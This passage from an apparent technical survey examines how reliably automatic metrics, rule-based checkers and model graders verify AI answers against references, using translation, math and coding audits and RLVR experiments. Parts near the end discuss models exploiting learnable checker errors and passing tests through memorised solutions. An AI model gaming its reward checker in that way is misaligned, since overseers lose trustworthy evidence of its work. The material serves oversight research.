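Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, defined as those that people scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the threshold that, in hindsight, best identified these translations. They reported F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged. For English to Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, Claude 4 73%, BERTScore 50% and chrF 17%. Yet chrF had ranked second at the segment level, and Claude 4 near the bottom. Some translation systems had produced the wrong language, dialect or script, which a person can spot immediately.

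Differences in scores are easier to interpret for whole systems than for single outputs. Lavie and colleagues estimated that if two systems' BLEU scores differ by at least 3 points, there is about an 80% chance that people would also find a significant difference in the same direction, though they warn that this doesn't replace human evaluation. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) examined single passages from eight models' translations of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Passages with similar metric scores often had noticeably different human ratings, and the correlation between scores and ratings was extremely weak for all four metrics.

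Some of this weakness comes from noise in the human ratings. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them. Between two translations of the same text, an annotator's scores favoured the same one as the experts' revised scores only 55% of the time on average. Even a perfect metric would correlate imperfectly with ratings this noisy, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a metric is bad. But a study that finds a low correlation can't show that the metric is good enough to judge single answers.

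References can still improve grading. In the 2025 contest, giving TASER a reference raised its segment-level accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549 and its system-level score from 0.833 to 0.846. MetricX-25, a metric trained on human ratings, also improved at both levels when it had a reference. A reference can supply a fact or phrase that the grader lacks, and a grader that also has the source can still rate a good translation highly when it differs from the reference.

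How much a reference helps depends on its quality. In five of the 2025 language pairs, people rated the reference above every machine translation. In three others, including English to Russian, the reference ranked around the middle, although a professional translator had written it. YiSi-1's system-level score was 0.16 lower in the second group than in the first, and those of BLEU, chrF and BERTScore were about 0.15 lower. The score for GPT-4.1, which didn't use the reference, was only 0.03 lower. The languages in the two groups differ in other ways, so the references may not explain the whole drop. An overseer whose own answers are no better than the model's would supply references like those in the second group.

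## Tests with deliberately reworded and deliberately wrong answers

Human ratings are noisy, and a correlation with them doesn't show which errors a metric misses. Researchers can avoid both problems by editing a correct answer so that they know in advance whether the new version is right. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for models that grade answers, uses edits that reverse the meaning, which should change the grade, and edits that only reformat the answer, paraphrase it or change its length, which should not.

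### A missing word and a paraphrase

Suppose the reference answer is "the patient should not take ibuprofen with warfarin". Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. One answer leaves out "not", and another is a correct paraphrase.

| Answer | Correct? | Word-overlap F1 | BLEU ($N=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the patient should take ibuprofen with warfarin" | No | 0.93 | 0.79 |
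| "ibuprofen must be avoided by anyone on warfarin" | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |

All seven words of the dangerous answer appear in the reference, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 7/8. The paraphrase shares only "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 2/8. Any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the dangerous answer.

The problem gets worse as answers get longer. If an answer repeats a reference of $n$ words but leaves one out,

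$$F1 = \frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1}$$

which is 0.93 for eight words and 0.997 for 200.

Embeddings raise the paraphrase's score much more than the dangerous answer's, but the dangerous answer still scores higher. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1 and every other word has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest partner. A score calculated like BERTScore would then give the paraphrase 0.70 instead of 0.25, because "avoided" and "anyone" now get partial credit. The dangerous answer's score would also rise, from 0.93 to 0.97, because seven of the reference's eight words still match perfectly and "not" now gets partial credit. Real similarities would differ, but averaging over words always dilutes the effect of a single one.

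Tests of real metrics support this. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 test whose designers inserted wrong names, wrong pronouns and negated verbs into reference summaries. ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. In a 2022 comparison on 11 datasets, BERTScore and word overlap both performed much worse than methods that test whether one text follows from another. However, that comparison measured consistency with a source text, not with a reference answer.

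### Challenge sets for translation

A *challenge set* is a collection of examples that each test a metric on a particular kind of error. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a challenge set of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example contains a source sentence, a reference translation, a good translation and a wrong one. A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score.

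Wrong numbers were not a big problem for most neural metrics in the 2021 WMT contest. Amrhein and colleagues thought that test was too easy, because the wrong translation was a copy of the good one with a number changed. Even word overlap can pass a test like that, since it gives the warfarin sentence without "not" 0.93 and an exact copy 1.0.

They therefore tested numbers and names at three levels of difficulty. In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album", and the wrong translation replaces "Madonna" with "Garza". The F1 scores below count every word.

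| Level | Good translation | Wrong translation | F1, good | F1, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worded much like the reference | Good translation with the name changed | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Worded much like the reference | Reference with the name changed | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Worded differently | Reference with the name changed | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Word overlap picks the right translation unless that translation is worded differently from the reference. An overseer usually faces this problem, because a model rarely words a correct answer just as the overseer did.

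In another of their examples, a speaker visited Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. The wrong translation swaps Oslo and Zurich but uses the same words as the reference, so its F1 is a perfect 1.0, while the good translation gets 0.62.

Sometimes the reference is ambiguous. In one English reference, nobody has tested a building's air quality "since we were elected". "Since" could mean "because" or "from the time", but the French source allows only the second meaning. A metric that compares the translation only with the reference can't determine which meaning is correct. Amrhein and colleagues recommend that metrics give more weight to the source and less to surface overlap with the reference.

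*ACES* (2023) reran the challenge set and found that only a random baseline scored lower overall than BLEU. No metric was best in every main error category, and two metrics built on large language models performed poorly.

#### The 2025 challenge sets

Lavie and colleagues summarise four challenge sets from the 2025 contest. One of them, CoDrift, contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Several popular metrics often scored these translations highly. CoDrift targets metrics that use the source but no reference, so this is a failure of direct checking. Measuring word overlap with a good reference would work better. If the irrelevant part is as long as the faithful part, precision is at most about 0.5, so F1 can't be much higher than 0.67 even if the first half matches the reference word for word. Comparison can therefore catch a long digression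 more easily than a missing "not".

The GAMBIT+ dataset tests for the opposite fault, scoring two correct answers differently. Its source texts mention a person's occupation without giving their gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. Every metric analysed showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions. The average normalised gap ranged from less than 4% to more than 100%.

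*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on very bad translations, produced by stopping the training of a Japanese-to-Chinese system early. The worst output was almost entirely nonsense, but UvA-MT, a metric that uses no reference translation, scored it about as highly as good translations. MetricX-25, which had a reference, also had some difficulty ranking the worst systems.

Knowles and colleagues also gave the metrics an empty source and an empty reference, so the correct translation was no text. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, which don't use a reference, gave some long passages scores near the middle of their range for real translations. BLEU would give any text here a zero. The test used only ten such passages, but it shows that a metric can fail on inputs its designers may never have tried.

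### Scoring a second human answer

In *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested metrics for question generation, a task in which a system receives a passage and an answer and has to write a question that has that answer. They asked people to write questions from scratch for 748 examples from SQuAD, then used the metrics to score these against the original human questions.

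| Who wrote the question | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 12.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-3.5, shown ten examples | 18.1 | 92.2 |
| BART, a small model trained on the dataset | 19.5 | 92.1 |
| A person told which words to include | 27.4 | 93.9 |

Both models scored higher than the people's first attempt. The people then wrote another question for each example, including words that the original question had taken from the passage. Their BLEU score more than doubled, although their first questions had already been valid.

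The models' higher scores don't prove that the metrics were wrong, since the models' questions might have been better. A second test, on 96 examples that required information from two passages, gives stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences that used many of the original question's words but weren't questions. The five reference-based metrics, including BERTScore, could detect a change of topic, but all of them gave these non-questions a higher average score than the new human questions. On the version of ROUGE that Nguyen and colleagues used, the non-questions averaged 0.40, the human questions 0.34, and random questions about other topics 0.10.

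Nguyen and colleagues propose a more direct check. A language model decides whether the text is a clear, grammatical question, tries to answer it, and counts the reasoning steps it needed. The check then compares the model's answer with the intended one. With a small Claude model, the score correlated at 0.71 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.38 for BERTScore. This method still compares an answer with a reference, but the answer is a short phrase, which can be worded in fewer ways.

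### Equivalent mathematical answers

A program can rewrite a mathematical answer without changing its value, so nobody has to judge whether the new version is still correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) started from 4,990 reference answers and used such rewrites to audit four configurations of answer checkers that are common in RLVR and benchmark scoring. Any rejection of an equivalent rewrite was certain to be a false rejection.

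Two of the configurations came from Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face. By default it reads LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models often write formulas, but it can be set to read only plain expressions. The third checker came from the DeepSeek-Math project and compares tidied-up strings. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra.

| Checker | Accepted, of the rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
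|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Three-stage checker | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math string checker | 95.2% | about 87% |

Xin describes the spread from 53.8% to 95.2% as a difference on identical inputs, but those figures exclude the kinds of rewrite that each checker isn't claimed to handle. The last column includes them, based on Xin's counts. The gap between the best and worst checker is still about 45 points, but the string checker no longer leads. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so reporting only the library's name isn't enough for others to reproduce the result.

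Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. For example, it rejected the code for one half when a full stop followed it. The three-stage checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted the rest. A training system that gives no reward without a verdict would treat those correct answers as wrong.

Xin also tested wrong answers. The three-stage checker's numerical comparison accepts an answer $a$ if it is close enough to the reference $a^*$:

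$$|a - a^*| \leq 10^{-4}\,|a^*|$$

This allows for rounding, but the permitted error grows with the reference. For a reference of 10,000 it is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. Among answers wrong by exactly one, it rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one. This pattern is not visible in the average false acceptance rate of 16%. When the task is to count the ways to arrange some objects, an answer off by one is wrong, however large the number.

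### Models that grade against a reference

A language model comparing two answers can ignore a stray full stop and should notice a missing "not". In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use a reference by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. For a question about what Iceland is made of, the correct answer was "volcanoes" and the plausible wrong answer was "glaciers". They put the right and wrong answers into full sentences and asked 13 models to grade them. They also tested what happened when the reference itself was wrong.

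The table shows selected results for 1,000 science questions.

| Grader | Accepts a wrong answer when the reference is right | Rejects a right answer when the reference is wrong | Accepts a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5% | 29.1% | 98.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.6% | 40.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 93.7% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 96.4% | 99.8% |

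When given a correct reference answer, the two GPT models accepted very few wrong answers, but the small Llama model accepted more than half of the wrong answers it graded. A weak grader can therefore fail even when it has the right answer.

The last column represents an error that the overseer and the model share. GPT-5 followed its instructions and accepted nearly all of these matching answers, although it had identified them as wrong when Lee and colleagues asked it about them separately. GPT-4o rejected about 40% of them. Lee and colleagues count these rejections as failures because the grader was supposed to go by the reference. The rejections would still be useful to an overseer who wants to know whether the model is right, since GPT-4o used its own knowledge to catch mistakes that the comparison missed.

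That safeguard works only when the grader can identify the overseer's answer as wrong. Lee and colleagues had kept only wrong answers that all 13 graders identified as wrong. In a separate test, they gave each grader its own mistaken answer as the reference, and the graders followed it about as reliably as they followed a correct one.

#### Small errors in long answers

Lee and colleagues changed the whole answer, which is easier to notice than one wrong detail in a paragraph. Gharsallah and colleagues tested smaller changes. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers of 250 to 700 characters. They then used a language model to write a faithful paraphrase of each answer and four versions with more and more factual errors. In an answer about American Independence Day, the first altered version only changes 4 July to 5 August. Later versions change the year and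 other details, and in the last, the colonies free themselves from Spanish rule.

Six open models, all now old, graded the answers against the original. Kendall's tau between grades and errors would be −1 if grades always fell as errors increased. For these models it was between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split each answer into separate claims before comparing them did better, at −0.94 to −0.96. One of these methods used GPT-4o-mini, and the others combined an open model with a small classifier that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

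These figures combine all five versions, so they don't show how often a grader detected the first error. Some changes also left the answer to the question correct. In the Independence Day example, the question was whom the United States had won its independence from, and every version but the last named the British. A grader that scored mainly on whether the question was answered correctly could reasonably have given the earlier versions high marks.

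Splitting an answer into claims makes single errors easier to find, but averaging can hide them. If an answer and its reference each contain ten claims and one of the answer's claims is wrong, the F1 is 0.9. An overseer trying to catch a dangerous instruction would have to look at the verdict on each claim instead of the average.

Gharsallah and colleagues also describe a 2024 test with 2,400 altered answers, in which graders missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. Graders that had a reference did better than those that scored an answer on its own or compared two answers.

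### From test results to real error rates

None of these tests shows how often the errors occur in practice. In the earlier formulas, $e$ was the chance that a wrong answer matches a right reference. It depends on which errors the model makes:

$$e = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the model's wrong answers that contain error type $k$, counting each answer once, and $e_k$ is the chance that the comparison accepts such an answer. A challenge set measures $e_k$ but not $w_k$, because its designers choose how many examples of each type to include.

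Suppose a checker accepts 90% of answers with a missing "not" and 2% of answers with a wrong name. If 1% of the model's wrong answers have a missing "not" and the rest have a wrong name, $e$ is about 3%. If half have a missing "not" and half have a wrong name, $e$ is 46%. The checker's results on the challenge set would be the same in both cases.

The mix of tests matters just as much for false rejections. About half of Xin's equivalent rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted about 97% of the other half, but only 79.9% of all the rewrites. Xin calls the audit's rates a lower bound on false rejections of real answers, but they could also be too high, because real answers may contain the awkward variants less often. One rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a false rejection rate of 10.4% on real answers to MATH-500, a set of competition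 problems.

Artificial errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier researchers who wrote all their test errors by hand because they had found systematic differences between model-written and human-written errors. Real mistakes can come with other changes in wording, which may make them easier or harder to catch.

Some evidence from real translations is more favourable to embeddings than the warfarin example. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compares models' English translations of Pali texts with three human translations by measuring the distance between their embeddings. Translations close to the human ones were substantially less likely to contain major errors, but closeness didn't rule them out, and distant translations could still be valid. The study therefore used distance only to choose which passages another model should examine, with a cut-off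 of about one and a half times the typical distance among the human translations.

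## Audits of answer checkers in use

Researchers can audit a checker to find out how often it makes mistakes in practice. They take real answers that it has already judged and have experts or more capable checkers judge them again.

Many audits re-examine only the rejected answers, and their results are easy to misread. The share of rejected answers that were correct is not the false rejection rate $\rho^-$, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If a model is right with probability $p$,

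$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{p\rho^-}{p\rho^- + (1-p)(1-\rho^+)}$$

If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, the share of rejected answers that are correct depends on how often the model is right. That share is about 9% when the model is right half the time and 47% when it is right 90% of the time.

### Short factual answers

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, audited exact match on 12 question-answering systems' answers to 301 factual questions. Two of the researchers judged every distinct answer using a search engine. They didn't know which system had written an answer, or whether it was the benchmark's own reference. A third person settled the 14% of cases on which they disagreed.

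Exact match understated the accuracy of every system, by 24 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, which scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. It tended to answer in long statements, which rarely matched the short reference answers exactly. When the researchers first showed it 64 sample questions with answers, its exact-match score rose by 21 points but its accuracy by human judgement rose by only four, so most of the apparent improvement was in format.

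The errors also changed the ranking. InstructGPT with sample questions came eleventh out of 12 by exact match and first by human judgement.

Language models were better than exact match at recognising correct answers, but they also accepted some wrong ones. People had rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave without seeing any examples, and 47 of these contained claims they could not find support for. When InstructGPT was used as a grader and given the reference answer, it accepted 30 of the 47. GPT-4 accepted nine. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that there was no substitute for human evaluation.

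### Answer matching with newer models

Two years later, Chandak and colleagues found that language models were about as reliable as people at matching answers to a reference. Their results are the best evidence for comparison, provided the reference is correct and the question has only one answer.

They compared answer matching with two alternatives. One was multiple choice, the usual format for benchmarks, and the other was to ask a model whether an answer is correct without giving it a reference. They measured agreement with trusted verdicts using Scott's $\pi$, the chance-corrected measure mentioned earlier:

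$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two graders agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often they accept answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

The first test used a small model's answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The trusted verdicts came from Math-Verify, the rule-based checker that Xin audited.

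| Grading method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching to a reference, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model that had the reference answer graded much better than a model about 400 times its size that didn't. Most multiple-choice grading errors gave the tested model credit for questions it couldn't answer without the options, partly because the options contain clues. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each, Chandak and colleagues trained a model to choose an answer without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time, about four times the rate of random guessing.

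Judging each option separately gave a good estimate of the model's average accuracy, about 50% compared with 52% from answer matching. But a $\pi$ of 0.43 at that accuracy means this method gave the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of individual questions. An overseer could use it to estimate how good the model is, but not to decide which answers to accept.

Math-Verify also compares answers with a reference, which weakens this test. Part of the near-perfect agreement therefore shows only that two comparison methods agree.

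#### Human grading

The second test used human verdicts. Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They collected responses from four models, 800 to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond questions. Two of the researchers independently compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether the question was specific enough to answer without the options, and whether it had only one correct answer.

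On the questions that passed both tests, the better models that compared answers with a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even a model with four billion parameters came close. Models that judged without a reference did worse. For two leading models in that group, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

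Only 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 493 of the 800 from MMLU-Pro passed. The researchers had already used a model to discard more than half of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. Law, psychology and history lost many of their questions, so the results mostly concern science and mathematics.

The human graders judged whether a response matched the reference, because they usually didn't have the expertise to judge whether it was right. If the reference was wrong, a grader and a model that compared answers with the reference would both reject a correct answer, and the study would count this as agreement. A model that used its own knowledge to accept the answer would lose points. The graders and models also shared a rule that numbers could differ by up to 1%, so they could accept 201 in place of 200 even when the answer was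 a count. Because both followed this rule, their agreement couldn't reveal the problem.

These results mean that comparing answers is no longer an overseer's main difficulty when a question is specific and has one correct answer.

### Mathematical answers that rules rejected

Much RLVR training still compares answers using rules instead of a language model, because rules are fast and take little compute. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited one such rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. A small model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had a final answer in the required format. Two other models then judged these responses and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found only one wrong answer.

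The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave about a million responses. If Prime Verifier accepted nearly all the others and they were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of correct answers. The true rate could be higher, partly because an answer that only one of the two models accepted counted as wrong. Results can be much worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions.

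Xu and colleagues sorted the wrongly rejected answers by the kind of mismatch. Differences in wording were the most common, followed by formatting and then notation.

| Kind of mismatch | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | $(-\infty, -5)$ | $k < -5$ |
| Algebraic form | $\frac{1-p^2}{3}$ | $\frac{-p^2+1}{3}$ |
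| Order | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Rounding | 1.27% | 1.3% |

Most of these are clearly the same answer. Whether 1.3% is correct depends on how much precision the question asked for, which Prime Verifier can't determine from the two answers alone.

These rejections waste training. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if the checker rejects every answer in the group, because each reward then equals the group's average. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers to about 50% of the questions, while language models judging the same answers rejected all eight for 35%.

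Xu and colleagues therefore trained TinyV, a small model that re-examines only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. Adding it to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Almost all of the gain came from a benchmark the researchers had built from hard-to-check answers. A second check of this kind can reduce false rejections but not false acceptances, because it does not re-examine the answers that the first checker accepted. It may also add false acceptances by approving wrong answers that the first checker rejected.

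A small audit in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) shows that rejecting correct answers can reverse a comparison between models. Three language models re-examined 164 mathematical answers that rules had marked wrong, and all three accepted 118 of them. In one comparison on the same questions, DeepSeek models scored 7.9 points below Qwen models under the rules but 6.9 points above them after the audit.

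Yang and Hou caution that they re-examined 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures in this comparison but only 24 of Qwen's 77. The imbalance makes little difference to Qwen's score, because 49 of the other 53 Qwen responses had reached the length limit without giving an answer. If the remaining four were all correct, Qwen would gain less than one point. The three models could still share errors, and nobody re-examined the answers that the rules had accepted.

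### Complex mathematical answers

Rule-based comparison is even less reliable when the answer is a matrix, an equation or a piecewise function. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rule-based comparison rejected the model's answer, $-4in$, when the reference was $-4ni$, because the model had ordered the symbols and typeset $i$ differently.

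To compare rules with language models, the researchers ran Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 on answers of this kind and drew 200 cases in which the two disagreed. Math-Verify had accepted the answer in half of these cases, and o3 in the other half. Two people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same verdict. They describe testing 13 model-based checkers on these cases but report results for nine, six of which are in the table.

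| Checker | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 3B | 81.6% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% |
| o3 | 94.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% |

Math-Verify and o3 gave opposite verdicts on all 168 cases because the researchers left out every case in which the two agreed. Math-Verify's 6% therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary answers, and the two scores had to add up to 100%. The result shows that o3 was usually right when the two disagreed, but the sample excludes any mistakes that they both made.

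The small differences among the top-scoring models mean little. GPT-OSS-120B beat o3 by two answers, and it was checking answers from itself and a smaller model in the same family. A clearer result is that Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did better than several models trained specifically to check answers.

The paper's precision and recall figures imply that Math-Verify rejected 70 answers that people considered equivalent to the reference and accepted 88 that people did not consider equivalent. The researchers had deliberately balanced the two kinds of disagreement, so these counts don't show which error is more common in practice.

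Checkers that agreed with people on most of these cases didn't always work well for training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on problems with complex answers, using different checkers to supply the reward. The model's average score on several benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, and to 16.3% with Math-Verify. With general-verifier, which had agreed with people on 83% of the cases, it fell to 9.5%.

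### Wrong keys and tests built around one solution

Even a perfect comparison gives wrong verdicts when the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several widely used datasets. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions have errors. So do about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which record whether individual steps of mathematical reasoning are correct. In a sample of questions paired with database queries, 62% had annotation errors. In another case, researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad training labels, but 16.4% were correct.

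In the earlier formulas, a key with errors in 11% of its answers is an overseer with $q = 0.89$.

Running tests checks code directly, but it can share a weakness of answer comparison if the tests fit only one solution. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, takes its tests from the changes that programmers made to fix real problems. The model sees a description of the problem but not the tests.

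OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail.
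- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, but the other 362 tasks may also contain flaws.

A model could still pass some of these tests if it had memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not mentioned in the task, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Passing such a test is weak evidence of programming ability, as is a matching answer from a model that has seen the answer key.

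OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. It explains that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

Some of the SWE-Bench Pro tests were too weak rather than too strict, so incomplete fixes could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least a third of those, even if it passed all the others. Broken tests can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

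### Which errors a better comparison can fix

The wrong verdicts in these audits have four main causes, and only two of them are faults in the comparison itself.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "s-block" rejected when the reference is "s block" | A better comparison |
| Valid alternatives | "The United States Postal Service" missing from a list of government monopolies | More references, a narrower question or direct checking |
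| Wrong key | "K'iche'" given as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, instead of "Mestizos" | A corrected key |
| Wrong verdict | 10,001 accepted when the reference is 10,000 | A better comparison |

The audit by Kamalloo and colleagues indicates how much a better comparison can achieve. Exact match had rejected 493 answers that people accepted. About half of these meant the same as the reference, and another 15% differed from it only in precision, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About 21% answered questions that called for a list or had many possible answers, and 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong reference.

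GPT-4 reduced the 493 false rejections to 137. It accepted most of the answers that differed only in wording or precision, but still rejected about half of the answers to list and open-ended questions. It did little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and questions with wrong reference answers. Chandak and colleagues had removed questions with several correct answers, which helps explain why their matching models did so well.

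Replacing rules with a language model can also introduce new errors. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500 but accepted no wrong ones. In the same study, a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only $0.838/0.336$, or about 2.5.

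## Experiments that optimise a model against the comparison

Audits measure a checker's error rates on a fixed set of answers. But training moves the model towards answers the checker accepts, so a checker that makes few mistakes at first may make many more later.

Suppose that out of every 100 answers a model gives, 20 are right and 80 are wrong. The checker accepts all the right answers and one wrong answer, which has an odd feature that the checker always accepts. The false acceptance rate is 1/80, or 1.25%. If training makes all accepted answers more likely in the same proportion until the model gives no others, about 95% of its answers will be right. The checker will accept all the remaining wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate will be 100%. But if the odd feature is easier to learn than the right answers, the model may end up giving only wrong answers with that feature, and its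 reward will be just as high.

### Random errors

Errors do less harm when the model can't learn what triggers them. Suppose a checker accepts each wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects each right answer with probability $b$, whatever else the answers contain. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-b$, and a wrong one earns $a$. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward is

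$$\mu = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b)$$

Subtracting it gives

$$\text{right: } (1-b) - \mu = (1-p)(1-a-b), \qquad \text{wrong: } a - \mu = -p(1-a-b)$$

A perfect checker would give $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

The language model that checked MATH-500 answers in Gupta and Joshi's survey had $a = 0.336$ and $b = 0.162$, so $J$ is about 0.5. If its errors were random and a quarter of the answers were right, a right answer would score 0.38 above the group average instead of 0.75, and a wrong one 0.13 below it instead of 0.25. Training would still favour right answers, but the signal would be half as strong. At $J = 0$ there is no signal, and if $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

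Some models learn well despite a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, although $J$ was 0.4. In another study in the survey, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. The kind of error also mattered slightly. In a test on programming tasks, a model scored 20.8 without errors. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

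A model that improves despite a noisy checker may not be learning from the checker. One Qwen model trained for mathematics gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones, while Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the Qwen model's training data may have already included the benchmark. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

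### Errors that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with ones that follow a pattern by adding each kind to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 further questions after training.

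| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of marking formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
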